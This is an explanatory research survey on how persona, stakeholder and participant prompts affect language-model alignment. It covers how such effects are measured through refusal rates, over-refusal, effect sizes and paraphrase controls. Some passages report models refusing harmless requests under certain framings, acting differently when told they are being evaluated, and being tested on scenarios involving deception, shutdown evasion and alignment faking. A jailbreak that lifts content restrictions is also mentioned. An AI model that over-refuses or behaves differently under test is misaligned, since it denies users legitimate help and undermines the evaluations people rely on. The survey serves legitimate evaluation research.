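# Testing Persona and Stakeholder Prompts as Alignment Interventions in Language Models

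## Framing prompts and how their effect on alignment is measured

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything that came before it. A developer can therefore change how the model behaves by putting a few sentences before the user's question. A framing prompt is added text that changes the role, audience or moral setting of a task but not the task itself. For example, a developer might tell the model that it is a physician, that a building's tenants will be affected by its advice, or that it is a party to the dilemma it is asked about.

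Researchers test such prompts as a way to make models safer, more honest or closer to human values, goals usually called alignment. Prompts are attractive partly because anyone with an account can write one, whereas retraining a model takes data, computing power and access to its internals. Measuring a prompt's effect is harder than writing it, because studies use "alignment" for different outcomes, compare their prompts with different baselines, and report the differences in units that can make the same result look large or small.

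### System prompts and training

Framing prompts usually sit in the system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) defines as the standing layer of instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its Claude apps start every conversation with one to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics objectively. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) distinguishes a user's prompt, which makes an immediate request, from system-level instructions, which set persistent constraints that take priority over that request.

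Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn input text into a prediction, and the adjustment carries over into every later conversation. A system prompt changes only the context, the text the model is working from, so its effect ends when the developer deletes it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) base their experiments in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* on this difference. They hold the weights, the input and the decoding procedure (the rule for picking each next word) fixed and vary only the prompt, so nothing else can explain a change in the output.

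*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested both prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make Qwen 3.5 27B's refusals offer some support to a person in crisis. One version of the model received a long system prompt describing such refusals, and another was fine-tuned (given a short extra round of training) on 7,019 examples. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's replies) then rated the answers to 500 risky requests. The fine-tuned model refused and pointed to outside help almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what the person had written. The prompt raised the overall rating without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

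Training also limits what a prompt can do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority, and a few hard rules apply regardless of what developers or users write. OpenAI trains its models to follow this scheme but acknowledges that they do not yet fully do so. A developer's framing prompt therefore acts on a model that has already learned, if imperfectly, how much weight to give such text. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a preprint on six models, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report an extreme case in which two models refused none of the harmful requests, whatever persona they received. Both had learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, DeepSeek's R1. The researchers attribute the result to the imitation data,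 which contained no safety examples and so left the models with no habit of refusing that a prompt could strengthen.

A system prompt can change a model's internal activity without changing its weights. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, also a preprint, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 queries through 17 open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with and without each of 20 short system prompts. They compared the internal activity layer by layer and counted a layer as changed if similarity fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed about 50% of the layers, safety instructions 7%, and near-empty prompts 5%. Usama and Chang infer that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. That may be right, but their queries were general ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing, where an instruction to refuse harmful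 requests would rarely apply.

Experimental prompts are also far shorter than real ones. The persona prompts in that study average about 14 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked, and those for chat assistants average 5,630 words. By their rough automatic count, 58% of the words in the whole collection concern tools and protocols, 5% safety policy and 3% identity or persona. In a real product, a framing sentence would sit among thousands of words about other things, and testing the sentence alone cannot show whether it would still work there.

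### Persona, stakeholder and participant prompts

A persona prompt assigns the model a role, such as "You are a safety monitor who checks every request for possible harm." The role may be a profession, a temperament or a function. Hu and colleagues used eight subject-expert roles and four behavioural roles, one of them a safety monitor.

A stakeholder prompt names the people affected by an answer and asks the model to weigh, voice or predict their views. One example is "Before you answer, consider what this decision would mean for the tenants, the landlord and the neighbours." Weighing, voicing and predicting views are different tasks, so a model can correctly predict that landlords will oppose a rent cap and still give their opposition no weight. Researchers also use the term "stakeholder framing" in different ways. Some mean that the model should balance several interests, and others that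 it should speak as a member of one group. In work on AI advice to managers, the term can refer to how much priority a recommendation gives to shareholders, employees or customers.

A participant prompt describes the model as a party to the moral situation, as in "You are part of this situation, and you owe care to the people in it." The clearest example is *I tested whether relational ethics reduces instrumental convergence*, a self-published experiment that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected. It uses a system prompt to ask the model to perceive the worth of the beings involved and to respond out of care rather than compliance, without ever telling the model to be safe.

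Real prompts often combine several kinds of framing. For example, "You are a nurse, and your patients are depending on you" assigns a role, names the people affected and hints at a moral bond. If such a prompt works, researchers can't tell from that result alone which parts are needed.

### What studies count as alignment

Studies most often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply requests that a model should decline, and the score is the share it declines. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these benchmarks, so over-refusal (declining harmless requests) needs a separate test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as the benchmarks for over-refusal. Both use harmless requests that sound dangerous.

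Other studies look at deception and power-seeking. The participant experiment used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, evade shutdown, copy itself, conceal its actions, hack, or pretend to be aligned. *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, introduces a benchmark for similar behaviour in agents that operate a computer terminal. Such tests record what a model does in a staged situation, so they are only indirect evidence of what it would do in deployment.

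Other studies measure how closely a model's answers match those of a human population. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, gave a psychological questionnaire on whether the world is safe, enticing and alive to eight models from six laboratories, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As a group, the models scored below the human average on every scale. It is not obvious that models should match that average, because a model that reproduced average human beliefs would also reproduce the mistaken ones.

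The last and loosest outcome is preference, the score that human raters or an LLM judge give a reply. Hu and colleagues count format, tone and following the user's intent as alignment, along with safety refusals, so a persona that produced tidier emails would improve "alignment" by their definition. Accuracy on factual questions is usually measured separately, and a prompt may also reduce it.

A single prompt can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. When Barmina and colleagues tried their supportive-refusal prompt on XSTest, the safety score on unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but over-refusal of safe requests also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, so the model handled 39 more unsafe requests properly and refused 27 more safe ones.

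Did the prompt make the model better at telling the two apart, or only readier to refuse? Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a preprint, answer questions of this sort with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

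d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses both more readily. If the XSTest safety score is read as a refusal rate, the supportive prompt raises d′ from 1.34 to 1.50 and lowers c from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the gain comes from refusing more requests of both kinds.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 models they tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. A small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the replies without seeing the prompts, and other judges settled the disputed cases. The refusal analysis used only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three proprietary models, so the finding is much firmer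 for the open models.

The two error rates can also rise together. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, early in a conversation, models with an assigned persona were more likely than the unprompted models both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

### The basic experiment

To test whether the safety-monitor sentence makes a model safer, a researcher runs a fixed set of tasks, some harmful and some not, under each of several system prompts, then compares the replies task by task. This paired design prevents one prompt from looking better because it happened to get easier tasks. The researcher compares the framing prompt with three others.

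| Rival | Example | What a win for the framing prompt rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No system prompt | The model would have behaved that way anyway |
| Control prompt | "You are a librarian who checks every catalogue card for possible errors." | Any text of that length and tone would have done it |
| Plain instruction | "Be safe." | Naming the goal was enough |

The baseline is the same model and task without the framing prompt, but studies differ on whether to include another system prompt. Usama and Chang used none, while Barmina and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant". Neither baseline matches what people use in a consumer app. Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to the API, where researchers usually run their tests. A prompt that improves on an empty baseline might add nothing to a product that already has a long system prompt.

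A control prompt matches the framing prompt in length and tone but lacks the ingredient under test. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families personas with details irrelevant to the task, such as a first name or a favourite colour, and used a program to check the answers against known solutions. Performance fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure reflects the most damaging irrelevant persona, and a typical name has a much smaller effect. But because irrelevant details can change scores, a study that compares an expert persona only with a baseline cannot attribute the difference to the persona's expertise. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with their R1-trained models, which improved on some tasks under any persona and did better under a random one than under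 the matching expert.

A plain instruction is the most important control for studies that make claims about ethics or identity, because it shows whether an elaborate frame does more than a direct request. The participant experiment had no such control, and its author acknowledges that the data cannot prove the relational frame differs from a well-made safety prompt. The *PsychoSafe* comparison has a milder version of the same gap. Its judge awarded points for psychological grounding and for referrals to outside help, which the long prompt had requested and the one-line baseline had not. A control with a short instruction to refuse kindly and name a helpline would show how much the rest of the prompt contributes.

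The number of these comparisons a study needs depends on the claim being tested. A company that only wants fewer harmful replies needs just the baseline comparison, provided it also checks for over-refusal. All of the comparisons are needed to show that moral participation itself changes behaviour.

The whole set then has to be run again on other model families, to rule out that the effect is specific to one company's training. A family is the models from one developer that share much of their data and training method. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve task performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI models, often without saying which ones. Testing more models does not necessarily add evidence, because the models may not be independent. Since its eight models share training data and recipes, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*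 reports whether they all moved in the same direction instead of treating them as a random sample. Each prompt condition also needs to be tested in more than one wording, and Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three variants for each.

Someone then has to score the replies, preferably without knowing which prompt produced each one (blinding). Preferably, the replies also contain no wording that reveals the prompt (frame leakage).

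### Measures of change and agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage-point change, p₁ − p₀, where p₀ is the rate at baseline and p₁ the rate under the framing prompt. Relative change divides that difference by the baseline: (p₁ − p₀) / p₀. The choice of measure matters a lot for the XSTest result. The gain in safety (19.5 points) is nearly twice the rise in over-refusal (10.8 points), but in relative terms safety improved by 33% and over-refusal grew by 82%, which makes the prompt look like a poor trade-off. Headline results tend to use the larger number. For example, the participant experiment's headline figure is a 23.4% reduction in power-seeking and similar behaviour, which is a fall from 36.36% to 27.87% of responses, or 8.5 points.

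Cohen's h compares two proportions on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a few points mean more:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

with the angles in radians. A fall from 50% to 42% and a fall from 10% to 2% are both eight points, but the sizes of h are 0.16 and 0.36. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The average effect in the participant experiment comes to about 0.18. Its most dramatic case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 69.47% to 28.95%, for which the author gives an h of 0.78. The formula gives 0.83, a small discrepancy that a reader can find only because the post prints both percentages.

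Hedges' g does a similar job for average ratings. It expresses the difference between two means in units of the ordinary spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples:

g = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)]

M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores under the two prompts, s is their pooled standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from its own group's mean) and N is the total number of replies. Suppose ten replies under a framing prompt average 7 out of 10, ten baseline replies average 6, and s is 2. The raw ratio is 0.50, and the correction lowers it to g = 0.48. Paired studies sometimes divide by the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences instead, which can produce a much larger value from the same data, so a reader needs to know which one the researchers used.

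A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. For a large sample, they usually calculate the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the amount by which the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 requests at baseline and to 20 of another 100 under a framing prompt, the fall is 10 percentage points and its standard error is about 6.1, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 2.

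The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prompt had no effect. In the same example, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.10, which means a prompt with no effect would produce a gap at least this large in about one study in ten. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the prompt has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The right test depends on the study's design, and this calculation assumes 200 separate, unrelated requests.

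Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Two raters who agree on 80% of replies, and who each label half of them harmful, have a kappa of 0.60. If each labels only one reply in ten harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 80% gives a kappa of −0.11. High raw agreement on a rare behaviour can therefore be no better than chance. Barmina and colleagues chose their LLM judge by comparing it with two human annotators on 50 answers and obtained kappas of 0.57 and 0.61, which are usually described as moderate to substantial agreement. They note that such labels are disputed, and they use the judge only to compare conditions, without claiming that it is as reliable as a person.

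## How far answers move when only the wording changes

A framing prompt gives a model a new role or moral setting, but it also adds words before the task. Rewording a prompt often changes a language model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. A framing effect is therefore evidence about the role or moral setting only if it is larger than the effect of rewording alone.

The preprint *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of switching the patient's gender and paraphrasing one sentence in the same 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender switch and 14.1% after the paraphrase. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like gender bias.

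They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that altered about the same share of the text. The matching matters because heavier paraphrases change more answers. On one question, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text and 14% when they altered 60%. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an edit having a larger effect than its matched paraphrase, and all five involved adding expressive language to the smaller model's prompts.

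Rerunning the same prompt is too lenient a comparison because it measures only the randomness in the model's word choice. In the same medical study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded that randomness, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

A paraphrase comparison can still detect a small but real effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to a woman changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But it consistently pushed the model towards "nurse", cutting the odds it gave to "professor" by roughly 40%. Paraphrases change answers in both directions, so a consistent shift in one direction can reveal an effect that a count of changed answers would miss.

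Wording can also change the size of an effect without reversing it. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, a preprint, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) told four small open models that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B then refused harmless requests more often, as scored by an LLM judge and a keyword list, while Qwen3 8B rarely refused anything. On one set of 200 requests, Apertus refused 29 after the original supreme-court sentence and 55 after a paraphrase of it. Llama refused 15 and 16. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that exact phrasing does not significantly affect their results. That is true of the effect's direction but not its size. They compared the legal sentences with no sentence and with a jailbreak that told the model its usual content restrictions did not apply, but not with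 a claim to an unrelated job, such as gardener, which might have caused some of the same refusals.

### One dilemma in two wordings

The largest shift comes from a March 2026 preprint, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, in which Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote. Anyone who chooses option A survives, but those who choose option B survive only if enough others choose it too.

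Scenario A describes the outcome for the individual. You will survive if you choose A, and you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. Scenario B describes the outcome for the group. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each version 20 times, with no system prompt and very little randomness, for a total of 3,280 replies. A program sorted the replies into A, B and non-compliant, and GPT-5.4 mini classified the ambiguous ones.

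Models chose option B in 4.3% of replies to Scenario A and 68.8% of replies to Scenario B. These rates count non-compliant replies, such as refusals and explanations without a choice, as not choosing B. There were 98 such replies in Scenario A and 166 in Scenario B. Without them, the rates are 4.5% and 76.5%, and the model families rank in a different order.

| Family | Models | Rise in option B, all replies (points) | Rise among replies that chose A or B (points) |
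|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama | 7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Doubao | 4 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Kimi | 3 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude | 14 | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen | 15 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Grok | 3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT | 18 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| GLM | 8 | 41.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini | 4 | 37.5 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Claude models ranked fifth on the published measure, but every Claude reply that made a choice picked A in Scenario A and B in Scenario B. DeepSeek was the only family whose change was not statistically significant.

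Wang and Zhang call their study observational because it cannot show why some model families changed their answers more than others. The families differ in training data, architecture and alignment training, and nobody assigned those differences at random. The label fits this comparison better than the one between wordings, since the researchers chose the wordings and gave both versions to every model.

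The two versions may differ in more than wording. The payoffs match on any natural reading, but Scenario A states that option A is safe, while Scenario B leaves the reader to infer it. Scenario B also omits the opening statement that every living human must choose. Some of the 64.5-point rise may therefore come from what each version makes explicit. Each version also has only one wording, so the data cannot separate the effect of the cooperative framing from the effect of a particular phrase.

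In an exploratory analysis, the gap between the scenarios was 76 points in replies without visible reasoning and 25 points in replies with it. Reasoning might make a model less sensitive to the wording, but the two groups of replies may come from different mixes of models.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Wording can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test becomes a poor guide to its behavior in deployment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats this as a threat to alignment evaluations in general. Burnat and Davidson's May 2026 preprint, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presents a protocol designed to measure this difference without confusing it with ordinary sensitivity to wording.

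Each request has two paraphrases, and each paraphrase is combined with three frames. The frames describe the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. They differ only in the clause that gives this description. The surrounding text, the speaker and the message's level of authority stay the same, because a model might otherwise respond to a change in who is giving the instructions. Each of the six combinations gets seven replies, one generated without randomness and six with it.

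The pilot used 20 requests, which gave 840 replies per model. Qwen 2.5 32B scored them without seeing the frame. Four of the five instruction-tuned models refused less often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame: Llama 3.1 8B by 19.6 points, Mistral Small 3.2 by 15.0, Phi-3.5 mini by 8.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 7.1. The last two differences were not significant at the conventional level. OLMo 3 7B Instruct refused 4.3 points more often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also refused 11.8 points more often under the evaluation frame than under the neutral frame, and that difference was significant (p = 0.007). The version of OLMo without instruction and safety training refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame, so the training may have reversed the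 effect.

The full protocol requires three people to check, without seeing the frames, that the paraphrases in each pair ask for the same thing. The pilot instead used an LLM, the same Qwen model that scored the replies. It rated 13 of the 20 pairs 4 out of 5 and the other seven 5. The codebook's example of a 4 is a pair in which one version asks at what blood alcohol concentration people are unsafe to drive and the other asks which levels correlate with impaired driving. OLMo's two main results held in the seven pairs rated 5, but people might have rejected pairs that the model accepted.

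The pilot also leaves out the most important comparison here, which is whether changing the frame affects refusals on a given request more than swapping its two paraphrases does. Burnat and Davidson postponed that test to a larger study of 480 requests. The pilot shows frame effects averaged over two wordings, but not that they are larger than wording effects.

The differences between families also depend on the scorer. When Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, scored the same replies, most of those differences were no longer significant. Its agreement with Qwen ranged from a kappa of −0.24 to 0.42, partly because it labeled some refusals unsafe for mentioning a dangerous topic. Scores also vary with the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Claude Sonnet labeled more replies harmful when its prompt described it as a "seasoned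 content safety specialist" than under two similar descriptions. An experiment therefore has to keep the judge's prompt fixed across conditions, and ideally try a second version.

A larger preprint suggests that statements about testing may affect models for reasons other than the belief that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the reply. The two statements imply nearly opposite things about whether the model is being tested, yet both made models more cautious, perhaps because both sound serious.

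Here too, the number of significant framing effects depended on the scorer. It was 21 of 140 with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, but only one with a keyword search for refusals. Nayan and colleagues also ran identical harmless prompts twice and found almost no difference. That rules out noise in their software but not ordinary sensitivity to wording, since the wording was the same in both runs.

A model also may not treat the frame in its prompt as true. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. An empty system prompt produced similar or higher rates, so a baseline with no system prompt may not be neutral.

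### Comparing types of rewording

In a five-day project in 2026, trainees on an AI safety course tested whether some kinds of rewording affect models' answers more than others. They used GPT-4o mini to produce 26 variations of each test prompt, from formatting changes and typos to changes in sentiment, and ran them on 14 models of widely varying ability. GPT-4o scored honesty and attempts at persuasion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The trainees published the results themselves, without peer review.

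The data did not clearly show that more capable models were steadier or that deeper rewordings had larger effects, though both were expected. The same rewording often pushed different models in different directions, and effects in one test rarely carried over to another. For almost every model, rewording the prompt changed sycophancy scores more than repeating the original did, but the evidence was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

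One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently raised sycophancy. Less capable models reacted more strongly, although a few weak Llama models largely account for that trend. Presenting a situation as hypothetical changes more than the wording, since it implies that nothing real is at stake, which makes it similar to a framing prompt.

The project used only seven original prompts and four replies per model for each variation, which is too little data to rank the types of rewording. The results do suggest that it is risky to apply an estimate of wording sensitivity from one model or test to another.

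### Writing several versions of both prompts

Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity to wording in each experiment. They write several paraphrases of both the framing prompt and the control prompt, run them all on the same tasks, and compare how much the answers vary within each set with how much they differ between the sets.

Framing prompts and control prompts both need paraphrases, because the control wording can itself produce an unusual score. In *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original models are when they invent alien creatures, one model averaged 5.16 under the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five paraphrases of it. A researcher who compared a new framing prompt with only the standard wording would probably have reported an improvement, regardless of the new prompt's content.

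Suppose five control prompts produce harmful replies at rates of 30%, 33%, 35%, 37% and 40%, and five versions of a safety-monitor prompt produce them at 24%, 27%, 29%, 31% and 34%. The averages differ by 6 points, but the rates within each set span 10. A study that used one prompt from each set could have reported anything from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise. The full comparison suggests that the safety-monitor role helps on average, but the benefit depends on the wording. A company that plans to deploy a specific prompt still has to test that exact wording.

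Part of the spread within a set is sampling noise, because even identical prompts give slightly different rates. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) includes a correction for the case where a model answers the same scenario n times under each wording:

σ² = max(0, s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here s² is the variance of the rates across wordings, p̄ is their average, and σ² is the variance due to wording. If five wordings have rates of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70% with 20 replies each, noise alone would produce nearly all of the variance between them, and the estimated standard deviation due to wording is about 1 point. With 200 replies each, the same rates would give an estimate of nearly 11 points.

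The paraphrases also have to keep the meaning, or the spread will include differences between tasks and hide a real framing effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 dilemmas with instructions to preserve every fact and option. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then checked each version separately, and the researchers removed any that either model rejected. They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. Across the 262 dilemmas in the final comparison, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift, so sensitivity to wording can be small.

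*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) comes close to the full comparison. It tested four prompt designs for making models act as human participants in psychology experiments, with one of them worded in three ways. Scores varied by up to 13.3 points across the three wordings. In all four combinations of model and experiment, they varied more across the designs than across the wordings. The comparison slightly favours the designs, because four scores tend to span a wider range than three. Only one design had paraphrases, so the wording of the other three could also explain some of the gap.

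Using the same number of paraphrases in each set avoids both problems. The results generalise to untried wordings only if the analysis also treats the paraphrases as a sample of all possible paraphrases.

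## Expert and safety-monitor personas

One of the most common pieces of prompting advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro et al., 2025) cites versions of this advice in documentation from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning is that experts' writing is more often correct than other people's, so a prompt that steers a model towards it should improve the model's answers. By the same reasoning, telling a model that it is a safety monitor should improve its responses to harmful requests.

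Hu and colleagues tested both expert and safety-monitor personas in their March 2026 preprint, which also introduced PRISM, a method for deciding when to use a persona. They concluded that personas improve safety and style but damage accuracy. Their data support the safety gain best, though they did not check whether the personas also increased over-refusal.

### The PRISM experiments

The six models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and the two small R1-trained models. Eight of the twelve personas were experts in the categories of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers. Those categories are writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths, coding, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), STEM and humanities. The other four personas were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each persona in versions of about 150, 75 and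 5 tokens, and Hu and colleagues varied each persona's position in the prompt.

MT-Bench has ten two-part questions per category, and Qwen3 32B scored the answers from 1 to 10. MMLU tested factual knowledge with 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models didn't write answers to these; a program recorded which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability. Three sets of harmful requests measured safety: 400 from HarmBench, 79 from JailbreakBench and at least 400 from PKU-SafeRLHF. By default, the tested model judged whether its own replies were refusals.

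The three versions of a persona differ in content as well as length. The shortest safety-monitor prompt is "You are a safety monitor." The longest also tells the model to consider the intent behind a request, explain its concerns, suggest safer alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. If the long version works better, that may be because of the extra instructions rather than the length.

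A persona in the system prompt replaces any default text there. Removing Llama's default prompt without adding anything lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%, so some of the accuracy lost under a persona may come from the missing default prompt.

### Checking the headline figures

Hu and colleagues report headline gains of 0.65 points in extraction and 0.60 in STEM on MT-Bench, a fall in MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a rise in JailbreakBench refusals from 53.2% to 70.9% with the safety-monitor persona. These figures are closest to the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, but the preprint's main results table gives somewhat different values for that model and very different ones for the others. Each cell below shows the score with the default prompt, then with the persona that matches the task.

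| Measure | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench extraction | 6.15 → 6.35 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 8.98 → 6.25 |
| MT-Bench STEM | 7.95 → 8.55 | 8.28 → 8.75 | 9.05 → 8.10 |
| MT-Bench average | 7.56 → 7.53 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 8.74 → 7.16 |
| MMLU (%) | 71.7 → 69.0 | 68.4 → 46.3 | 59.8 → 58.4 |
| JailbreakBench refusals (%) | 55.7 → 69.6 | 19.0 → 29.1 | 68.4 → 68.4 |

Qwen's extraction gain shrinks to 0.20 in this table, less than the average gain of 0.55 across all twelve personas, most of which have nothing to do with extraction. The STEM gain is the full 0.60, but it is based on ten questions and is about as large as the printed margins for the two scores combined (±0.39 and ±0.18). Qwen lost 0.65 points in coding and 0.85 in humanities, so its overall average barely changed. Mistral did worse with the matched expert in all eight categories.

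The JailbreakBench discrepancy probably comes from the choice of baseline. In the main table, 53.2% is Qwen's refusal rate with an empty system prompt, and its rate with the default prompt is 55.7%, so part of the headline rise comes from using the empty prompt as the baseline.

### Do personas weaken recall?

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, by predicting vast amounts of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that a persona strengthens these later habits but weakens the model's use of knowledge from pretraining. If so, personas should help with writing, roleplay and safety, and hurt performance on MMLU, maths and coding.

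As predicted, all three models in the table did worse on maths, coding and MMLU with the matched persona. The predicted gains were less consistent. Refusals of harmful requests rose for all three models, but roleplay improved for only two, and writing improved only for Qwen, by 0.10.

However, lower scores do not show that the model failed to recall what it knew. In the social science part of MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost access to its knowledge would guess and score about 25%. A score below that is more consistent with favouring one letter almost regardless of the question. The prompt may have disturbed how Llama picks a letter while leaving its knowledge of social science intact. Asking for written answers or shuffling the options would help distinguish between these explanations.

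Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant persona in that test because they had no matched expert for social science. They did the same for MMLU's "other" category. Qwen's whole loss in the main table falls in those two areas. Its scores with the STEM and humanities experts equal the baseline to the decimal place, which is surprising and hard to reconcile with the idea that expert personas generally lower accuracy. The loss was also not specific to matched personas. Averaged over all twelve personas, MMLU accuracy was 66.9% for Qwen, 49.1% for Llama and 58.4% for Mistral, close to the matched results or below them.

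In a peer-reviewed EMNLP 2025 study, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models, including the same Qwen and Llama models, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. They used one-sentence personas and had the models write out their answers. For every model, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on at least 78% of tasks, and a collapse like Llama's would have been obvious. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that the long personas or the letter-based scoring caused much of the damage in the PRISM experiments.

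Expertise added little in their study, though. Moving the persona one step closer to the subject of the task, for example from an unrelated field to a related one, raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8 points. But very narrow specialists significantly lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice the share on which they raised it.

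Basil and colleagues found little benefit from expert personas in commercial models. Their technical report, which has not been peer reviewed, covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers ran each question 25 times per prompt and compared the answers with the known solutions. No expert persona reliably improved the science scores. On MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by 8.9 points with an engineering expert persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on the science questions when the prompt described it as a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With twelve prompts and six models, a few such odd results will occur by chance.

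### Names and favourite colours

Irrelevant details can affect accuracy as much as expertise does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models twelve names and six favourite colours, then recorded the worst result in each set. The drop of almost 30 points mentioned earlier comes from this worst-case measure, but the average drop was also significant in a regression that used all the names and colours.

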